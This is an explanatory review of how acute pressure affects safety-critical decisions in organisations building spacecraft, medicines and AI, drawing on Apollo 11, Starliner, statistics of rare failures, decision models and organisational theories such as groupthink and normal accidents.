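# Decisions under acute pressure in organisations that build advanced technology: what the evidence shows and which preparations help

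## What acute pressure is, and which choices it affects

Acute pressure is a short period in which people must make a choice while the stakes are high, time is short or they feel threatened. In organisations that build rockets, aircraft, medicines, driverless cars or AI systems, the choice may be safety-critical, meaning that an error can cause serious harm. Such choices are usually about whether to launch, release, halt or report something. Much of the research comes from aviation, spaceflight and medicine. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same kind of choice.

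The first Moon landing depended on a decision made under acute pressure. On July 20, 1969, during the descent, the computer guiding the lunar module showed alarm codes, 1202 and 1201, that only a few people in Mission Control understood. The fuel gauge showed barely enough to land, according to the historian Hersch in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, and there was no time for a long debate. Steve Bales, the guidance officer in Houston, had to judge whether the landing could go on. Aborting would have meant giving up the landing, but continuing with a broken computer might have killed the crew, because no astronaut could land the craft without its help.

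NASA did not abort, largely because the team had prepared for such alarms. Fifteen days earlier, a simulation supervisor, Richard Koos, had set off a 1201 alarm in a practice landing. Bales could not work out what it meant and wrongly aborted. The next day Koos put the team through four more hours of training on alarms, and Bales's colleague Jack Garman wrote out by hand a list of the alarms and the correct responses, as Monash Lens' *Koos control* recounts. Adler (1998), who wrote part of the module's software, explains the codes in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*. The computer had seven small blocks of working memory and five larger ones to allocate to its jobs. Wrongly set radar switches kept adding jobs that had no real data to process. When the blocks ran out, the computer raised an alarm, restarted, and resumed the steering but not the surplus radar jobs. Engineers at MIT had tested that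 restart at length, so the correct response was known before the alarm went off and the team only needed to have it at hand.

### The parts of pressure

Boin and 't Hart (2007), in *The Crisis Approach*, define a crisis by threat, urgency and uncertainty, and add that it depends on shared perception, so people can disagree about whether there is one. Acute pressure can be smaller in scale than a crisis. An engineer with an hour left before a launch review may be under it while the rest of the company works as usual.

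Time pressure means having less time to decide than the person or group would otherwise take. A deadline alone does not create it, and Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, treat time constraints, such as deadlines, separately from the pressure that people perceive. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, tested the effect of perceived pressure while keeping the time limit the same. They had 163 students draw 100 cards each from four decks, two of which paid well per card but lost money over time. They told everyone to choose within two seconds, but told one group that this was typically enough time to learn the game and the other group that it typically was not. Students who thought they had enough time drew about 61 of their 100 cards from the other two decks, and the rest drew about 55. This was a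 card game for play money, and the gap was less than half a standard deviation, so it is limited evidence about decisions in organisations that build advanced technology. It does suggest that when a manager announces that there isn't enough time, the announcement itself may make decisions somewhat worse.

Stakes are what people stand to gain or lose. *Effects of Acute Stress on Psychophysiology in Armed Tactical Occupations*, a review of research on police and similar work, defines performance pressures as those that make a good result seem more important. Stress is the response of body and mind. The textbook publisher OpenStax describes it as the product of judging whether an event threatens harm and whether one has the means to cope. On that account, Garman's list would have informed the controllers and also lowered their stress.

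Threat, the prospect of harm to oneself, to others or to the organisation, needs separate treatment because it can change how much evidence a person wants. The finding of *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* is in its title. Its example is a pop in a dark alley, where taking a champagne cork for a gunshot costs little. In a control room a false alarm can cost the mission. It is also unclear whether the effect holds when the threat is to a contract or a career, since then the bad news itself may be what people fear. (Another idea, threat rigidity, is that threatened groups take in less information, centralise control and fall back on habit.)

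Production pressure is the lasting pressure to meet schedules, budgets or competitors' pace, and it creates the conditions for acute pressure. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a case in which a clinic's anaesthetist called in sick, the staff were desperate to keep to the day's schedule, and a colleague from the operating rooms stepped in at the last minute. He made a mistake he had never made before, and the patient needed extra sedation and about half an hour of help with breathing, but suffered no lasting harm. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said of the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026).

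Long strain does not necessarily ruin performance by itself. In *Stress and Cognition*, a NASA-funded review, Bourne and Yaroush (2003) looked at studies of cosmonauts and Antarctic crews and found that people held up well if they were ready for their tasks and knew that the ordeal would end. They could not say how an emergency affects people who are already under long strain, which is the case that matters most for a company in a race.

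### The choices that recur

| Choice | Typical moment | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or stop | An alarm during a landing; strange behaviour by an AI model in training | The operator on duty if there are minutes; a programme head or executive if there are days |
| Release or hold | Launching a crew, selling a medicine, opening a model to the public | Senior management, with a regulator's approval where the law requires it |
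| Escalate or stay silent | An odd test result, a doubt about a part | Whoever sees it first, often a junior engineer, a tester or a contractor |
| Disclose or wait | A failure that outsiders do not yet know about | Top management, usually with its lawyers |

The person who knows most often lacks the authority to decide, so the other choices depend heavily on the choice to escalate. On Starliner, staff outside both Boeing and the NASA office in charge felt particularly excluded, and people on the ground felt overwhelmed by frequent meetings, according to Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures*.

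At AI companies the lines are less settled. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern about the company's own work: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Such a rule would require somebody to justify continuing, rather than stopping, as is usual in organisations under production pressure.

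Release also involves more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, for use by the company's own staff and for use by the public, because a model can cause trouble before any customer uses it. The company also might not decide alone. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with customers approved one by one.

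### Bad decisions that end well

Decision quality means how well a choice used what people could know at the time, regardless of how things turned out. NASA's decision to fly a crew on Starliner was poor by this standard, even though nobody came to harm. Uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022 had each revealed problems with the thrusters, but NASA launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in the capsule on June 5, 2024. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, its thrusters malfunctioned, and for a time it could not fully control its motion. Control was restored before docking.

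In February 2026 NASA nonetheless declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. It conceded that its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. For the return trip, NASA kept Wilmore and Williams on the station and brought the capsule back without them, and it landed in New Mexico. Someone who judged only by results would approve of the decision to launch and call the empty return a waste, and both judgments would probably be wrong.

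People judge decisions by their results, even when they know better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with how each had ended. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments with 692 people, under a plan registered in advance, and got the same result.

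Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know what happened overestimate how foreseeable it was. It can strengthen outcome bias, which distorts how people judge the decision itself, because ignoring a danger looks worse if the danger now seems obvious. Boin and 't Hart remark that most crises seem to come with warning signals that are "particularly recognizable in hindsight". Before the crisis, those signals are mixed with many others that turn out not to matter. A fair judge of the Starliner launch would therefore ask how often spacecraft with similar thruster trouble had flown without incident, and how the engineers interpreted the trouble before June 2024. The results of the two earlier flights count against NASA because the agency had them when it made its decision.

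### Why rare failures are hard to learn from

A rocket that fails on 2% of its flights has about a two in three chance of completing twenty flights in a row without a failure. A team that skipped a check before each of those flights may come to accept the warning signs as normal, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, should show the team that the risk remains, but outcome bias, the tendency to judge decisions by their results, makes people more likely to count them as successes.

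After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%; at any higher rate, a record without failures would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in a procedure, and gave it for more than 30 cases.

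A product that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 1%. Expected failures are the number of uses times the failure rate, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to AI models in service. For a product with a million uses a day, 1% means up to 10,000 failures a day. Halving the tests to 150 doubles the upper limit to 2%, or 20,000 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. A team that halves its testing to meet a deadline will still see zero failures, and that result alone doesn't show how much less the tests now rule out.

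These numbers are realistic. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two thousand test runs per model typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1,500 failures per million uses. The researchers also couldn't tell whether extra training had made failures rarer, because the tests typically found none before or after it.

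Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change a tester's beliefs. If a tester starts out thinking a model is equally likely to do harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, then after 520 prompts without harm (the size of one well-known test set) they should still give the higher rate a 44% chance. If the two possible rates had been 1% and 0.5%, the same result would have cut the chance of the higher rate to about 7%. Kaur concludes that such tests are good evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones, and that developers can calculate which case they are in before they start.

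The rule assumes that trials are independent and that the tests resemble real use. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a language model's outputs are not always independent. Testing 300 rewordings of one question may therefore provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests. Also, 3/n is a ceiling on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the ceiling as the likely rate in a decision, out of caution, may backfire. For example, a new brake with 300 clean tests would look ten times as dangerous as an old one with 3,000, though neither has ever failed. The remedy is to also use everything else known about the brake.

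Spacecraft builders have to base their confidence in a capsule on engineering and tests of its parts, because two flights without a failure are still compatible, by the exact formula, with a failure rate as high as 78%.

### What carries over from one industry to another

Theories offer predictions but don't give the size of any effect. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but Bourne and Yaroush call laboratory stress mild and marginal compared with a real emergency, and think it is risky to generalise from one to the other. Administrative records cover thousands of real choices, though busy days differ from quiet ones in more ways than workload. Researchers who watch or interview people at work learn what those people noticed and feared, but usually study only a few places. Accident investigators reconstruct one chain of events in great detail, but they already know how it ended.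 For many choices inside AI companies, the only record is the company's own, and the company decides what to include.

A finding from surgery or spaceflight should apply to an AI company only if it depends on something the two settings share, such as the limits of memory or the reluctance of junior staff to contradict a boss, and not on the equipment. The time scales should also be similar, because a drill that helps a crew with ninety seconds to act may do nothing for executives who have two weeks and a competitor's launch date. Finally, the outcome measured in the original study must predict harm in the new setting, and faster or smoother teamwork may not predict it.

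The hardest condition to meet is that somebody already knows the right response. Garman could write his list because the MIT engineers had built the computer and tested what it did when its memory ran out. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI doubts that safety arguments for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds new complexity. When a model does something nobody has seen before, there may be no known correct response to put on a list.

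## Theories of how pressure changes decisions

Pressure could make a decision worse in several ways. A person may settle for too little evidence or overlook part of it, a group may silence doubts, a company may reduce its safety margin over years, and competition may make it seem impossible to be cautious without falling behind. A theory about any of these helps with choosing preparations only if some observation could count against it, and several of the best-known theories are vague about what that observation would be.

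### Settling for less evidence

The drift-diffusion model is the standard mathematical account of quick choices between two options. Someone who must judge whether an alarm is real takes in evidence that is partly noise, keeps a running balance between the two answers, and decides when the balance reaches a threshold on either side. The threshold a is the amount of evidence the person demands, the drift v is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and s is the strength of the noise. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give two formulas:

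error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

If v and s are both 1, a person with a threshold of 1 takes 0.76 units of time on average and is wrong 12% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the average time to 0.23 units and raises the error rate to 27%. Researchers usually assume that a demand for speed lowers the threshold, as *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks* explains.

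Pressure might instead leave the threshold unchanged and halve the drift, because a frightened person gets less information from each reading. The error rate would again be 27%, but the decision would take 0.92 units of time, longer than without pressure. People who decide hastily and people who take in less information can therefore make equally many mistakes, and only their decision times distinguish them. If people under pressure made more errors without getting any faster, a lower threshold could not explain the errors.

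Haste can also be rational. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 saves 0.53 units of time and adds 15 errors per hundred decisions, so it is worthwhile whenever a unit of delay does more harm than about 0.28 of an error. Bogacz and colleagues add decision time and error rate, each weighted by its harm, and for any pair of weights one threshold minimises the total. This threshold is 0.5 when an error is 2.2 times as harmful as a unit of delay, and 1 when it is 5.6 times as harmful. Even when an error is a thousand times as harmful, the best threshold is only about 3.8, at which the person is wrong about once in 2,000 decisions and takes five times as long as with a threshold of 1.

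During the Apollo 11 descent the fuel was running out, so every second of delay added danger and a quick decision was right. A launch that can be postponed is different, because delay costs money while an error may kill the crew. The consequences of delay and error may also fall on different people. A manager who answers for the schedule but not for an accident can set a threshold for acting that suits the manager but is reckless for everyone else.

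Waiting helps little when the evidence is very clear, because a small amount is enough. It also helps little when the evidence contains no information, because the best policy is then to guess at once, as *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* also notes. Waiting can't prevent some errors. Bogacz and colleagues consider the case where the drift varies from one decision to the next and sometimes points towards the wrong answer. If the average drift is twice its standard deviation, at least 2.3% of decisions will be wrong however long people take. Similarly, running a flawed safety test for another month wouldn't correct the errors caused by the flaw.

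The form of the time limit also affects accuracy. Someone forced to answer at exactly 0.76 units of time would be wrong in 19% of cases, against 12% for someone who takes 0.76 units on average but chooses when to stop. The second person can answer clear cases quickly and spend the time saved on unclear ones. On this reasoning, a team that can divide its hours freely among twenty reviews should do better than a team with a fixed slot for each.

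People may also start out leaning towards one answer. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives an error formula that allows for this. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a launch team starts halfway towards "go". The team would wrongly stop a safe rocket 3% of the time and launch an unsafe one 36% of the time, three times as often as a team that starts neutral. Requiring people to justify continuing, as OpenAI has proposed for its large training runs, would move the starting point towards "stop" but cause more false alarms.

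All these numbers show the direction of effects rather than their size. The model describes simple choices that usually take seconds, with evidence arriving at a steady rate, whereas a launch team can order a new test or redefine the question.

### What people notice and which options they consider

The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that strong emotion "acts consistently to reduce the range of cues that an organism uses" (quoted in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*). This narrowing helps when most of the available cues are irrelevant, but it does harm when a task requires many cues, because the person starts to miss ones that matter. If he was right, a pilot under pressure should get better at holding one gauge steady and worse at working out a fault from six gauges. Narrowing would not explain the results if both got worse to the same degree.

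Davis, Hogan and Hart (2024), in *Myths of trauma memory*, find considerable support for the link between emotion and narrower attention, but they also find that it is hard to predict what attention will narrow to. A witness to an armed robbery may remember the gun but not the robber's face, which the police need. This seriously weakens the theory, because a researcher who decides afterwards which cue was "central" can fit it to any result. The cause of the narrowing is also in some doubt. According to Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, most readers take Easterbrook to attribute the narrowing to arousal, while Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw.

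Irving Janis and Leon Mann's 1977 conflict model describes when people search carefully for options. People who see no serious risk in their present course continue it, and those who see no serious risk in an obvious alternative switch to it. If every option looks risky, people search carefully only if they have hope of finding something better and enough time to look. Without that hope, they avoid the problem and explain away bad news. If they have hope but too little time, they become hypervigilant, which *Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy Following Prenatal Diagnosis* describes as seizing whatever looks best without examining its consequences.

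The theory therefore predicts that people search most carefully under moderate stress and less carefully when stress is low or high. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested this with questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or were planning to. Of four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives considered had the predicted curved relation to stress, and the relation was weak. Opening a factory takes months, so the result is better evidence about ordinary strategy than about acute pressure. But the theory is supposed to cover big decisions in general, and the study gives it poor support.

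Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision describes how people who are good at deciding fast do it. An experienced commander recognises a situation as a familiar type, and so knows what to expect, which signs to watch and what usually works. The commander imagines carrying out that action, does it if it seems likely to work, and otherwise adjusts it or considers the next idea. The commander never compares several options side by side. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects work that takes a similar approach, including a chapter that rejects classical decision theory as a standard for judging most human decisions.

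Klein developed the theory from fieldwork, but it can also be tested in a laboratory. It predicts that an expert's first idea will usually be good, and that time pressure will harm experts' decisions much less than novices'. Both predictions hold only where experience has taught the right lessons. When a new kind of failure looks like an old one, an expert who relies on recognition will take the wrong action quickly and confidently.

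### Groups that close ranks

Janis had earlier proposed groupthink as an explanation for American foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In his account, it arises when a close-knit group is cut off from outside advice, its leader has revealed a preference, and the stakes are frightening. Agreement is comforting, so members keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for consent and stop looking for alternatives. *Anxiety and defective decision making*, a conceptual paper, proposes that anxiety starts the process and leads to premature agreement unless something intervenes. Evidence that close-knit groups under threat voice as many doubts as loosely knit ones would count against the theory.

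In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton objected that every case on which Janis built his theory involved an external threat, so the threat may have started the groupthink and the group's closeness may have had little to do with it. They also cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions. Psych Safety's online summary of their paper, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, describes this argument as still underused.

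Their own theory was threat rigidity. A threatened person, group or organisation turns to the response it has learned best, as less information comes in and control moves up the hierarchy. Psych Safety points out two qualifications that later writers often drop. First, a group pulls together if it blames an outside cause and expects to win, but if it blames its own failings or expects to lose, cohesion falls, leaders lose control and dissent appears. Second, rigidity is often useful, because the response that worked last time is probably right when conditions have changed only a little. It does damage when the old lessons no longer apply.

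This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since it can now explain both unity and quarrelling. To test it fairly, researchers would have to establish whom the group blames before looking at how it behaves. Staw and colleagues based their argument on existing research, and their evidence on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) conclude that threat-rigidity theory is popular after more than four decades of use, but that researchers have not kept to its assumptions and core arguments and have developed it little. They ask for clarity about which threats produce rigidity and for studies that follow organisations over time. Part of the problem is that the theory defines "threat" broadly. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied a company during layoffs, restate the definition as an external event that people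 expect to harm their vital interests. That covers a lawsuit, a rival's launch and a fire in the engine room, which probably do not all affect a group in the same way.

Newer work is better designed. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment, an outside event that affected only some firms, and found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research less adaptable. They also identify conditions under which firms stay flexible. But research strategy changes over years, so these findings may not apply to people in a control room with ten minutes left.

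### Margins that wear away

Acute pressure does more damage when an organisation has already used up its safety margin. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle lost in 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way an organisation can lose that margin, which she called the normalisation of deviance. A part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers study it, conclude that the risk is acceptable, and record the conclusion by the proper procedure. They then treat the behaviour as expected, and compare the next, slightly worse instance with the new standard rather than the original one. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. Evidence that managers had seen the danger clearly and hidden it would point to a different explanation.

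Relying on earlier decisions can be reasonable. Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, work out how an ideal observer should decide a series of related cases without being told which decisions were correct. The observer should start each case leaning towards the last answer, by an amount that depends on how reliable that answer was and how likely things are to have changed. If the last answer had an 88% chance of being right and there is a 10% chance that the situation has since reversed, the observer should start the next case 80% confident in the same answer. An engineer who ignores the chance of change starts at 88%, and one who also takes a harmless flight as proof that the last answer was right starts at nearly 100%. Nguyen and colleagues also find that the observer does best by spending the most time on early decisions,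 because later ones depend on them. This gives organisations a reason to treat the first waiver of a safety limit as the most important one.

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a different explanation of how organisations drift towards accidents. He described work as taking place within three limits: beyond the first the organisation goes broke, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third there is an accident. Managers try to stay away from the first limit and staff from the second, through many small, sensible savings of money and effort. These savings move work towards the third limit, which nobody can see exactly. On Rasmussen's account, practice would move towards danger even without warning signs, whereas Vaughan's mechanism requires warning signs for people to explain away. If an organisation had plenty of money and staff and its standards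 still slipped one reviewed exception at a time, that would favour Vaughan's account over Rasmussen's.

### Whether good organisation is enough

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or observe, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought the requirements for managing them conflict, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and exact obedience.

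Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, found organisations that seemed to manage both. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, leaders put safety first, crews trained constantly, and several people checked the same thing. When the work sped up, authority passed to whoever knew most. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

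Much of the dispute is about backups. If two sensors each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, both fail at once in one of every 10,000 uses. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both sensors, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both fail in about one of every 1,000 uses. Perrow would add that a backup is another part that can interact with the others, and that people take more risks when they know it is there.

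The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, so it looked like strong evidence for the high reliability school. If that school was right, the archives should contain few near misses and show that the military had learned from them, whereas Perrow's theory predicted many near misses, some of them caused by the safety systems.

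Sagan found many near-accidents involving US nuclear weapons. On an October night in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide mistakes, which limited how much the organisation learned. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's normal accident theory better than high reliability theory.

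Defenders of high reliability theory can answer that the officer on the runway was the kind of backup the theory recommends. This answer has some force, but it also lets them count every near miss as a success. Sagan went looking for near misses and did not know how many alarms were handled properly, so he could not estimate the rate of near misses. He did show that decades without a nuclear accident are weak evidence that an organisation is reliable.

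The two views may be easier to combine in practice than in theory. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009) synthesise earlier work in *Reexamining threat rigidity* and conclude that high-reliability principles can reduce rigidity, as can crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and speak up. Less rigidity would improve decisions in an emergency, but accidents could still happen.

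### Rivals who trade safety for speed

The theories so far all involve some flaw in how people or organisations work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how danger could arise between competitors who make no mistakes. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The winner is the team with the highest score after its safety level is subtracted from its ability. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

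Suppose no team knows any ability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth e times the safety level. In return it accepts ε more risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, dropping all precautions is worth half of the whole range of ability, and the formulas give these chances of disaster:

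| Race | No ability known | Each team knows its own | All abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, hostility and extra rivals never lower the danger and usually raise it. Surprisingly, knowledge raises it too, because a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to take risks than one that does not know where it stands. In other cases, where ability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is more likely to be a strong team with no need to take risks.

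The model makes strong assumptions. It has one race with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. Precautions only slow a team down, although real testing also catches faults that would cause delays later. The model includes no regulator, and no customers leave after a bad release. All teams know exactly how their safety level affects risk and agree that a disaster would be equally terrible for everyone, so the model leaves out disagreement about the danger. It also has no time limit, so it describes production pressure and is connected to acute pressure only through the effects of delay. When a rival is close behind, the company loses more from each day of delay. In the accumulation model, this lowers the best threshold for the company, but not for the people outside it who would share in the disaster.

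### Where the predictions collide

In the accumulation model, an expert's experience could appear as a higher drift, say 3 instead of 1. If time pressure then halves the threshold from 1 to 0.5, the expert's error rate rises from 0.2% to 4.7%. That is a much smaller rise in percentage points than the novice's, but it is a nearly twentyfold increase. Klein would expect little change in a familiar situation, because the expert's first idea was already good. A study that counts only common errors could easily miss the difference between these predictions, even though rare errors matter most in safety-critical choices.

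Threat rigidity also conflicts with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people who face a sure loss tend to gamble to avoid it. Threat rigidity predicts that a threatened company will fall back on habit, while prospect theory predicts that it will take a bold risk. George and co-authors (2006) combined the two theories to predict how organisations respond to threats to their legitimacy. If a company's habit is to launch, both theories predict a launch, so launch decisions are useful for comparing them only when the habit is to wait.

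When a team blames a failure on its own design, groupthink theory predicts that members will unite if the group is close-knit and anxious, while threat rigidity theory predicts that they will quarrel openly. The theories also imply different remedies, because appointing someone to disagree would be pointless in a team that is already divided.

Threat rigidity theory predicts that authority moves up in an emergency, whereas the Berkeley researchers saw it move down to whoever knew most. Both may be right, but about different organisations. According to the theory, people under threat do what they have learned best, and the carrier crews had practised handing over authority.

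The two sides also disagree about what a long record without accidents means. The high-reliability school sees it as a sign that the checks and training work, while Vaughan and Rasmussen would expect safety margins to shrink during such a period. An inspector can find out which is happening before an accident occurs by comparing the limits that engineers accept today with the ones they accepted five years ago.

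## Laboratory experiments on individuals and teams

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to work under pressure, so a difference between the groups must come from the pressure, from something that came with it, or from chance. Case studies can't narrow down the causes in this way, because the hurried teams may also have been badly run. Experiments are limited, though, because ethics boards won't let researchers put students in real danger. The pressure is usually a countdown on a screen, a hand in ice water, or a speech to a panel of stern strangers.

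Many of the results below are standardised differences, meaning the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Time pressure and risk

In most experiments, people take fewer risks when they are hurried. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, pooled 213 effects from 83 papers with 65,574 respondents. Time pressure reduced the preference for risk in 61.5% of the effects and increased it in 38.5%. This count ignores the size of each effect, and some of the effects are probably noise.

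Belli and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to four kinds of difference between the studies. The first is the type of time limit. People took more risks under an absolute limit than under a relative one, and fewer under an ambiguous limit than under an objective one. The second is how prominent the bad outcome was. People under time pressure were more cautious if they had read a description of the risk than if they had learned it by experience, and if the outcome was presented as a loss rather than a gain. The third is how severe the outcome was, and people were more cautious when making an actual choice than when reporting their attitude to risk. The fourth is how vulnerable people were to the outcome.

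These differences don't give a single prediction for a launch, because a launch window that closes at a known minute should push people towards risk, while talk of losing the crew should push them towards caution. The finding about experience is the most worrying, because a manager may have learned the risk from twenty flights in which a rare failure never occurred. These findings need careful interpretation, since the 83 papers were not randomly assigned a type of time limit and also differ in other ways.

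*Tempus Fugit* (2013), by Martin Kocher and colleagues, reports two experiments on risky choices under time pressure. Time pressure had no effect on choices between possible gains but made people more averse to risk when they could only lose. When both gains and losses were possible, it made people more attracted to gains and more repelled by losses, depending on how the options were framed. Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid losses, but time pressure seems to weaken this tendency when the sums are small.

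### Errors that look like boldness

When people choose risky options more often under time pressure, they may want more risk or may just be making more random mistakes. Suppose people choose the riskier of two gambles 40% of the time normally and 45% of the time when hurried. Random mistakes could explain the increase, because choosing entirely at random would bring the figure to 50%.

Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, set out to tell these apart. In their first experiment 43 current and former students in Basel made 240 choices between gambles, half with 30 seconds for each choice and half with two. The share of risky choices rose from 36% to 40%. The researchers then fitted a model with two parts:

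U = EV + β × SD

probability of choosing y over x = Φ((U(y) − U(x)) / θ)

U is the value of a gamble to the person, EV is its average payout and SD is how widely the payout varies. β is the person's taste for risk, which is negative for people who dislike it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and θ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices. Time pressure should raise β if it makes people bolder, and θ if it makes them sloppier.

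θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32, and β hardly moved. Take two gambles whose values differ by 0.2 on the model's scale. By the formula, a person chooses the worse one 9% of the time without time pressure and 27% of the time with it.

A second experiment, with 60 psychology students, gave the same result. It also included pairs in which one gamble was worse whatever the person's taste for risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, participants chose it in 3.3% of cases without time pressure and 9.7% with it. When it was the safer one, the share rose from 16.8% to 22.5%. Some participants also seemed to switch to simpler methods under time pressure, such as comparing only the lowest payouts. The estimated share using these methods rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment, but the change in the second was too uncertain to rely on.

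When pressure makes safety-critical choices more random, the added errors mostly don't cancel out. If a reviewer should refuse 99 of every 100 launches, only one can be wrongly refused, so nearly every added mistake is an approval that should have been a refusal. An outsider who saw the record would probably conclude that pressure had made the reviewer bolder, even though it had only made the reviewer's choices more random.

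### The people who miss the deadline

In many time-pressure experiments, some participants fail to answer in time. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018) showed in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* that excluding these participants can seriously bias the results.

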